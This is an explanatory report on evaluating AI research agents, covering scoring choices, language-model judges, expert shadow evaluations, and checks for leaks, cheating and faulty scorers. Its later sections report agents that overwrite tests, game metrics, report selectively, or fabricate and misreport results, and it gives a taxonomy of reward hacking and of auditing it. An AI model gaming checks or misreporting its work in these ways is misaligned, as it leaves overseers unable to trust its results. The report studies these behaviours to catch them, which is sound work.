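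## Choosing the score and how much of it the agent sees

A budget limits how much an agent can try, and the score determines which attempts count as progress. Evaluators choose the form of the score, who or what assigns it, and how much of it the agent sees while working.

| Choice | What it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Agents that reach the pass mark, even narrowly or only sometimes | It ignores all progress below the mark and beyond it |
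| Continuous score | Agents that make steady small gains | An average can hide failed runs, and many small adjustments can score as much as one discovery |
| Program as grader | Work whose quality evaluators can define in advance | It misses requirements that nobody coded and can reject valid solutions |
| Checklist | Thorough work that follows instructions | The result depends on how many items there are and who reads them |
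| Language model as judge | Work that reads well | The judge may be lenient, or prefer text written by AI |
| Visible validation score | Fast trial and error | The agent may fit accidents of the validation data |
| No visible score | Agents that can build a measure of their own | A poor result may only reflect a wrong guess about the goal |
| Final score on held-out data | Solutions that still work on new examples | The new examples usually resemble the old ones, so success elsewhere remains uncertain |

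### One set of runs, two rankings

Suppose two agents each attempt the invented training task five times. As before, the starting script's loss of 4.10 scores 0 and the expert's loss of 3.70 scores 1.

| Agent | Final losses | Average score | Passes at 3.70 | Passes at 3.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.76, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78, 3.80 | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 3.68, 3.70, 4.06, 4.06, 4.10 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

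A is ahead on the continuous score and with a pass mark of 3.80, but B is ahead if passing means matching the expert. A company that can run an agent several times and keep the best result may prefer B, while one that has to use the first result should prefer A. METR's time horizon needs a pass mark for every task. Jaffe and Sherburn did not use it, partly because their tasks have continuous scores and no natural pass mark.

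A continuous score depends on which result counts as zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide an agent's result by the result of the withheld method. On their task about learning new categories, the GPT-5 agent's best run scores 0.91 (80.4 / 88.0), even though it did worse than the older method in the starting code, which reached 86.8 percent. If the older method counted as 0 and the withheld one as 1, the run would score −5.3. That score is not very informative either, because the two methods are only 1.2 points apart and the scale magnifies small differences.

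The way evaluators combine tasks matters too. For their measure of final performance, Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over tasks, counting a complete failure as 0.01. An agent that matched the expert on seven tasks and failed the eighth would score

$$\left(1^7 \times 0.01\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.56$$

An ordinary average would give about 0.88. The geometric mean therefore favours agents that do reasonably well on everything.

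### Validation scores and hidden test scores

In TasteVal, the agent sees its score on a validation set, but the result comes from a test set it never sees. Both sets come from the same source. If an agent submits 36 models of equal quality and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score will probably overstate the model's quality, because the agent has selected partly for luck. The chosen model's test score does not have this bias.

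The hidden test set corrects only for luck in the validation data. A training run can also go unusually well by chance, producing a model that is truly better and tends to score higher on the test set too, even though the method is no improvement. Researchers can detect this only by repeating the run.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the validation and test scores of the submissions that models chose as their final answers. The gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models. Models in between had larger gaps and were also worse at picking the submission with the best test score. OpenAI's o3 was an outlier on both measures. It sometimes chose submissions whose validation scores poorly predicted their test scores.

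In ResearchGym, the agent can call the grader and see its score on each sub-task. This makes the goal clear and avoids failures caused by submission format, but it also lets the agent adjust its method to the grader's data.

### What happens without a visible score

A fast score with little noise turns much of research into search. The agent can propose a change, check the score, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. It needs good ideas about what to try, but it never has to decide what counts as progress. Researchers at AI companies often have to build their own measure and notice when it stops tracking what they care about. Agents in TasteVal rarely have to do either, because scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes and has little noise.

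To find out how much the visible score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation set, the validation scores and the scoring function from four of their tasks. In the new instructions, they disclosed that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, though they kept enough of the description to stop luck from determining the outcome. Two Anthropic models attempted each task six times. The table shows their compute multipliers relative to the best human expert, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

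| Model | With the score | Without the score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Neither drop was statistically significant, since both intervals for the share kept include 100 percent. With only four tasks, the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of more than four fifths. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that progress is slower on tasks without a visible score, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The human experts could see the score, so the multipliers for models that couldn't see it are a lower bound on how those models would compare with experts who also couldn't.

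In nearly all of these runs, the models made their own measure. Opus 5.0 frequently used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and scores on these held-out sets often predicted the test score poorly.

In the nine-language sample task, an agent's own score could mislead it. The training pool is unfiltered web text, full of menus and cookie notices, while the test set is filtered, high-quality text. An agent that set aside part of the pool to test its models on could reward a model for predicting cookie notices. It might also weight each language by its share of the pool, so that Zulu would count for about 0.2 percent of the agent's own score, when it counts for 11 percent of the real one.

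The experiment removed feedback and information about the goal together, so it cannot show which removal mattered more. Evaluators could separate the two effects by telling the agent exactly how the score works while withholding the results.

### Code that passes tests but is not usable

An automated score can differ from a user's judgment even when the scoring program works as intended. In METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the human authors' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes), including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

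All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One also had a fault in its core function that the tests it passed had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. A checklist that requires every item can therefore give a zero to work that is two thirds finished. These projects have unusually high standards, and METR's staff judged the patches rather than the projects' maintainers.

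The follow-up, METR (2026), used four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source software. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR used this figure to adjust for inconsistency in the reviews:

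$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of the agent's patches that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

An acceptance rate of 34 percent thus becomes 50 percent. The adjustment narrows the gap between the agents' automated test scores and their acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24, but maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Evaluators who compare a program with human reviewers therefore need to measure how consistent the reviewers are, or they may blame the agent for the reviewers' disagreements.

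METR warned against reading the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. The agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

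Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to a patch often check for one specific change and may fail a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

The five models in the 2026 comparison came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to current models, which may write cleaner code. Evidence about newer models comes from different tasks. In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology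 Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training may help explain why judgment lags behind. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies can easily train models against those checks. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify. If so, a benchmark made only of easily checked tasks would overstate how fast overall research ability is growing.

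### Language models as judges

When no program can score the work, evaluators often ask a language model to judge it. This costs far less than hiring experts, and recent judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, and those from the weakest judge at 0.43. Agreement was lowest, for both people and models, on whether an idea was sound.

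*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for completed AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert's choice between two reports 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed 58 percent of the time. There were only ten pairs of reports, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 54 to 80 percent.

Some of these comparisons flatter the judge. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts. But an average of two opinions is less noisy than one opinion, and so is easier to agree with. If any two experts correlate at $r$, a third expert of the same kind should correlate with the average of the first two at

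$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.78}} \approx 0.63$$

By this standard, even the best judge did slightly worse than another expert would have, but 50 proposals are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

Other tests have been less favourable to model judges. *Ideation Arena* (2026) used more than 6,000 votes in which experts compared two research proposals. Fourteen model judges matched the experts' preferences on overall quality 60 to 73 percent of the time, and most did worse on feasibility.

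*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Across 25,139 sets of ratings, no model judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. The judges, which included DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are much older than GPT-6 Astra, and this age gap probably explains part of the difference from *InsightPro*.

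A correlation can hide such leniency. If an expert gives three ideas scores of 2, 5 and 8 and a judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is perfect. The judge would rank agents correctly, but with a pass mark of 6, it would pass all three ideas, while the expert would pass only one. Evaluators who want a pass rate therefore need to check whether the judge and the experts pass the same ideas.

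Judges can also favour work like their own. Bao and colleagues tested two judges for this, and both rated models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 1.1 and 2.3 points on a nine-point scale. *IdeaScientist* checked whether judges preferred systems built on models from their own family. The bias was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude 4.8, so *IdeaScientist* used Qwen as its main judge, even though Claude agreed slightly more with the other judges.

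A judge that agrees with experts may still fail to predict which ideas will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, reviewers' scores fell more for models' ideas than for human ones after researchers had carried them out. A judge that perfectly reproduced the reviews from before execution would also have overrated the models' ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose to score with programs rather than model judges, partly because earlier work had found that judges' scores correlate poorly with results and that agents can raise those scores with superficial novelty. An evaluator who has to rely on a judge could carry out a random sample of the ideas, including some with low scores, and check whether the ideas it scored highly do better.

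## Open-ended questions graded by experts

Open-ended research questions don't come with a score, so evaluators need experts to read the finished work. A cheap way to get expert reviews is to submit the agent's paper to an academic conference.

### Blind peer review

In 2025, papers by two AI systems passed blind peer review, in which researchers judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, was accepted into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

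Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence of research ability, partly because reviewers are inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both figures hold if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. Both would accept the same 12 or 13, and each would accept another 12 or 13 that the other rejected, for a total of about 25 disagreements.

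Developers can also take advantage of this inconsistency, because generating another paper costs them little. If each paper has an independent probability $p$ of acceptance, the probability that at least one of $n$ papers gets in is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. If the developer reports only that one, the system looks far more reliable than it is. Sakana AI's result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is known.

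AI reviewers are also inconsistent. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), one model recommended minor revisions to an AI-written paper, while another reviewed it twice, recommending major revisions once and rejection once.

### From publishing an app to shadowing a study

Kapoor and colleagues advocate open-world evaluations, in which evaluators closely read a few long attempts instead of scoring many. After surveying ten such evaluations by various groups, they started a project called CRUX to run new ones regularly. In its first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves steps that coding benchmarks leave out, such as signing the app. The agent succeeded. Judging a research paper is harder than checking whether an app is in the store, which anyone can do.

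In August 2026, the project therefore introduced what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation for research. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and tries to answer it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorized the authors' answer or find it online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

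The first two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other asked for a detector that warns when a certain kind of model has become less accurate because its data have changed. The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

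Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with different companies' models. It had $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs, its own computer and full web access. It could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. The agents had five days, but both handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated "weak reject", so the evaluators gave them a sixth day. The evaluators also stepped in to fix a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

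### How the detector project went wrong

The models in the second question make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, using labelled examples supplied at the time of use and no further training. If new patients differ from those in the examples, the predictions may get worse without any visible sign. A useful detector has to flag drops in accuracy but not harmless changes in the data, such as a hospital recording weight in different units. The question also required the solution to use something specific to this kind of model.

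The agent considered six approaches that used the model's internal workings and rejected all six within 14 hours. It then changed its goal from finding a detector that used these internals to arguing that they offered no advantage, and began a paper about that negative result. The paper also recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions.

The agent spent most of the remaining time refining this paper. When a missing system directory kept crashing four rented GPU machines, the agent found and fixed the fault. It also noticed a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding. It went through ten rounds of AI review, all ending in a weak reject, and submitted the final version with two hours left and 59 percent of its model credits unspent.

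Viet Nguyen, the original study's lead author, gave it the lowest possible overall score. Nguyen objected mainly to the claim, based on a few failed attempts, that no such method could work, and called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The recommended alarm was also very close to published methods. It beat two rivals on artificial changes to the data but did much worse on real ones, where its probability of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Guessing would give 0.50.

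Nguyen did not dispute the individual results and wrote that these signals had not worked in earlier experience either. A program that checked only whether the experiments ran and the numbers were right might have passed the paper.

### Two rejections

The authors of both studies rejected the agents' papers with confidence:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
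| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The personality paper had a weakness that could easily raise the agent's score on a scored task. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a related list. A model could do well on this measure by using more cheerful words without becoming more cheerful in any wider sense. The agent had also chosen its five main traits by hand, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten.

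The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, did literature reviews that impressed the authors, and solved every technical problem except the fault in the scaffold. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Sub-agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

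From the logs, they identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment about evidence.** The agents tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and abandoned them on the strength of those tests.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** When AI reviewers attacked the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning it.
- **Too little backtracking.** They reran individual experiments but never restarted a project, although they could have given a fresh sub-agent a clean start.
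- **Poor awareness of resources.** The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Like the other agent, it used less than half of its model credits.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to turn them away without review.

The second failure is especially informative because the agents had good advice. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it objected to the detector paper almost as Nguyen did, saying that six failed signals do not prove there is no advantage. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviewer's accuracy is unknown, since a program that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate on these two papers.

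The list is a more reliable account of what the agents did than of why they did it. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to abandon early conclusions. Each of these explanations would call for a different remedy.

### Scaffolds and newer models

A fault in the scaffold could have caused some of these failures. OpenClaw crashed because of a technical conflict with Anthropic's models, and each crash forced a restart in which the agent lost part of its working memory. This happened 14 times in the detector project and five times in the personality project. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers had similar flaws despite the different numbers of restarts. That comparison is weak, since the two projects also addressed different questions.

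Their repeat of the detector project is better evidence. They used another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the scaffold its developer built for it. The new agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new, though it did find a real dataset with the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial datasets. The first agent had underspent its budget, but this one spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. A badly designed scaffold could explain the underspending alone, but two agents misjudging the same budget in opposite directions suggests a more general difficulty with planning. The repeat covered only one of the questions, though, and the reported expert scores are for the two original papers.

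Both models are now out of date, and the newer Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of its stronger model Fable 5 on frontier AI research, so it could not be tested fairly. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, but do not seem to have published results yet.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

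The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that it "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa marked this as a comment to leave out of a real review, but it shows how hard it is to set one's own approach aside. The reviewers also coauthored the shadow evaluation.

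Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that other experts can judge. Many of the faults, such as a main text with no results figures or a conclusion that goes further than the experiments, do not depend on the reviewer's taste. Blind reviewers would probably have rejected both papers too, though perhaps with less extreme scores. The bias would matter much more for a borderline paper. Researchers could measure it by giving the same reviewers a second paper on the same question, written by people in six days, without telling them which was which.

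That second paper would also supply a missing baseline. The original authors had months and far more GPU time than the agents. A conference with the NeurIPS figures above rejects about three quarters of its submissions, nearly all written by people, so an agent that falls short of its standard is not necessarily worse than a typical researcher. The agents left some of their budgets unspent, which suggests that more time would not have saved their papers, but nobody has shown what a skilled person would have produced in the same six days.

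The choice of questions can also introduce bias. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for thinking it unlikely that AI that improves itself will soon run away towards superintelligence, and they would like people who disagree to join future studies. For this study, they recruited coauthors with other views and asked 12 collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction gave the agents a 30 percent chance of at least a "weak accept" from the authors. The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering, where nine of 11 expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. Collecting forecasts in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that everybody expected the results, though it cannot make two questions representative.

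### Turning an expert's standard into a checklist

Part of the work in a shadow evaluation is having an expert read every paper. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists did much of their work before the agents started. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own research and specified what a successful paper on each would have to establish. An AI system turned these conditions into checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The agents received the conditions along with the original paper, code and data, so they did not have to guess the standard.

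About half of the 15 problems have no single measure to improve. In one, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and has to decide which experiments would show this. A paper passes only if it meets every condition in three groups: honesty, completeness and the scientist's standard of success.

None of the 135 papers by nine agents passed, and 114 failed the honesty check. The most common reasons for failing that check were claims of work the agent had not done, differences between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. Newer models did better on honesty. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the check on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's on six, and Opus 5.5's on four. The other six agents never passed it.

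These results look much worse than those of the shadow evaluations, which found no significant dishonesty, but the two used different standards. A single unsupported number fails the checklist, even if it was an innocent mistake, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a result more attractive. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so people or another model need to check its own high honesty score.

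The checklist made it possible to grade more papers. Grading all 135 took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. But the checklist also limited the expert's freedom to object to problems nobody had foreseen, such as measuring cheerfulness by counting cheerful words.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing grades for AI models based on the standard it uses for its employees' work. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

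Some requirements are much easier than others, so a score of 65 percent does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to replacing the staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the percentage was real, but the conclusion was wrong and would have misled a colleague who relied on it.

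Epoch's test can also show when a model succeeds at a task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings.

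Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent when graded by hand and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A company choosing between them on the index alone would have missed a 17-point difference in how well they did Epoch's work. How far that difference would hold elsewhere is less clear. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of

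$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

On that assumption, a gap of 17 points is unlikely to come only from which tasks Epoch happened to pick, but the true gap could easily be 5 or 30. All the tasks also come from one organization with its own house style, so a model that makes cluttered charts by Epoch's standards might suit another employer well.

### Sample size and repeatability

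Expert graders can identify when an agent answered the wrong question, chose evidence that could not support its conclusion, or mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery. These errors mostly go undetected in tasks with a fixed question and scoring method. One well-documented case can show that an agent is capable of such an error, but estimating how often it happens requires many more cases.

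Suppose an agent fails on all of $n$ independent questions. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run of failures 5 percent of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For two questions, this limit is 78 percent, so the two rejections alone cannot rule out an agent that usually succeeds. The low scores and the similar faults in the repeat make that unlikely, but this is a judgment about the quality of the work, not a statistical result. For the 15 problems that each agent attempted in *Into the Unknown*, the limit is 18 percent. Lowering it to under 10 percent would take 29 questions. At $3,000 each, they would cost up to $87,000 in model credits for one agent, plus the cost of GPUs. They would also require 29 teams willing to share unpublished work and review the results. People's time may be the greater obstacle, since the team behind the two shadow evaluations spent over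 a hundred hours reading logs.

Shadow evaluations are also hard to repeat exactly. Their designers call the method repeatable because new unpublished papers can always replace the old ones, but the answer to each question becomes available once its paper comes out. The personality study is already public, so a newer agent with web access could read the answer. If next year's agent does better on a fresh pair of questions, the questions may have been easier or the reviewers more lenient. Evaluators who want to measure progress could run the old and new agents together on each fresh question and have the original researchers grade both papers without knowing which agent wrote which. This would double the model use and reviewing, but both agents would face the same question and reviewers.

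## Checking tasks for leaks, cheating and faults

An expert who reads an agent's paper may notice that the agent copied its answer or that the question was impossible. A scoring program catches only the problems its designers anticipated, so the designers have to look for faults before and after the agents run.

Zhu and colleagues turned this work into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that a passing score shows the agent solved the task. When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, they found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

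### Solving the task, then trying to break it

A designer should first have a person solve the task. This shows that a solution exists and that the instructions, files and scorer work together. Keeping a solution that a script can rerun also helps detect when a task has stopped working. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that the broken tasks lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

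Next, someone should try to get a high score without doing the work. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests that decided their scores and reach 100 percent without completing a job. Fixing such a flaw can make the scorer reject honest work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which agents' successful exploits guide repairs to the scorer, and a further check confirms that legitimate solutions are still possible.

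For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn first checked each task's written specification, then did trial runs with agents, and then had people attempt the task. Running agents before people saves human time, but until someone solves a task, evaluators may mistake an impossible one for a difficult one.

### Reading the pilot runs

Pilot scores alone don't distinguish a good task from a faulty one. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent build benchmarks for other agents, with a language model reviewing each version. In one version, the task files contained the answers, and the near-perfect scores looked like those on an easy task. Low scores were also ambiguous, since they can come from a broken task or a wrong grader as well as from a hard task. The reviewer rejected one version as infeasible even though its scores were the lowest so far in that run and would otherwise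 have marked it as the hardest and best.

Surprising results are a good place to start reading. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking whether easy tasks are impossible when agents keep failing them, and checking for shortcuts when agents succeed only on hard tasks. In CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, agents consistently passed one type of attack because of a shortcut in the set-up. Removing the shortcut lowered their success rates by 10 percent.

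The pilot for *Automating ML for Science* gave agents 12 scientific tasks with the original researchers' code. Agents gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by testing only on a favourable part of the data or replacing the official measure. They may not have intended to cheat, because research code often has no clear measure or fixed test set. After the pilot, the team reproduced each published baseline, fixed the data splits, and moved the test data and final scoring out of the agents' reach. Its auditors flagged none of the later runs. The team made all these changes at once, and the final set also included other tasks, so the result does not show which change helped most.

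### Testing the scorer

Before the main runs, designers should give the scorer empty, random and deliberately wrong submissions. These tests would have exposed the fault in τ-bench that let agents pass by returning nothing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*) found that WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, also gave full marks to an empty submission.

Plausible but wrong submissions are a harder test of a scorer. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for GPUs. Its scorer varied the numbers in the test inputs but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so programs that would fail on other inputs could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The submissions used to test a scorer should also include correct solutions in an unusual form, to show whether it wrongly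 rejects them.

### Searching for leaked solutions

Designers can search the web for solutions to a task and to similar problems, and compare publication dates with the date on which each model's training data end. The usual precautions against contamination protect against different leaks:

| Precaution | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Late publication date | Recall of the solution by models whose training data end earlier | Web search; models trained later |
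| Private task | Both recall and web search, while the task stays secret | Reuse of public solutions to similar problems |
| Withheld method | Copying from the code supplied with the task | Recall and web search, once the paper is public |

Keeping tasks private makes outside scrutiny difficult. Zhu and colleagues could find faults in ten benchmarks because all ten were open, and they recommend publishing both the tasks and the scoring code. Outsiders cannot check TasteVal's eight private tasks in this way. The nine-language task is public, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not use it in the benchmark, so readers can use it to judge the style of the tasks but not to find errors in the ones that produced the results. Evaluators could allow more scrutiny by giving an outside reviewer confidential access or by publishing tasks once they retire them.

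Some leaks show up only after the runs. *RSIGym* checks for 13-grams (sequences of 13 consecutive words or tokens) shared with the evaluation tasks, and traces the origin of the models that agents submit. Exact matching can miss paraphrases. Recall from training is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the logs. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 runs on science problems by hand and found three in which the model had relied on memory without using any tools. Their audit did not cover such cases.

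### Kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task does not permit or intend. Li and colleagues sorted the cases they saw in research agents into eight kinds:

- fabricating results
- tampering with the scorer
- using held-out data to train, choose or run a model
- leaving unfavourable results out of the reported score
- replacing the required data, model or test with an easier one
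- submitting trivial or recycled work
- exploiting known features of the test data
- exploiting a quirk in what the scorer measures

Cheating can be hard to tell from ordinary research. Starting from an existing model or shortening an experiment is often sensible, and whether it counts as cheating depends on the task's rules.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found selective reporting on their task of matching images with captions. Claude Code ran two versions of its method. One scored 79.0 percent at finding captions for images and the other 79.3 percent at finding images for captions, but each scored 0.1 percent in the opposite direction. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. Both numbers were accurate, so checking their accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers invalidated the results.

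### Auditing the finished runs

Cheating can occupy a tiny part of a long run. Li and colleagues collected 169 runs with reward hacking, which had a median length of over a million characters. The median run had 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands was one. They asked language models to identify those commands and measured precision $P$, the share of flagged commands that were hacks, and recall $R$, the share of hacks found. They combined the two as

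$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and the best model, Opus 5, averaged about 65 percent. This does not mean that auditors miss a third of dishonest runs, since noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding the exact command. A language model had also planted the hacks in 128 of the runs. And because every run contained a hack, the test could not show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

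Evaluators can narrow the search by looking at scores first. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of tens of thousands of training sessions at a time. When many sessions had exactly the same score, it was usually because agents could earn it with a constant answer. The auditors also reconstructed what agents had submitted in the three best sessions in each environment, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

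An automated auditor needs testing too. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested theirs on planted examples of known kinds of cheating and improved its instructions until it worked. For *Automating ML for Science*, auditors from three model families caught every known case from the pilot. Three other agents also re-audited half of the final runs, in case the main auditor was lenient towards its own model family, and the verdicts agreed.

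For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave an auditor built on Opus 5.5 the task, transcripts and logs of each run. The auditor classified every submission, and people checked the ones it flagged. Official submissions determine the final score. The auditor flagged none of these from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning effort. It flagged 4 percent from Opus 5.0 at medium effort, 8 percent from GPT-5.4 and 10 percent from the older Kimi K2.5. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which occurred in 33 percent of invalid submissions.

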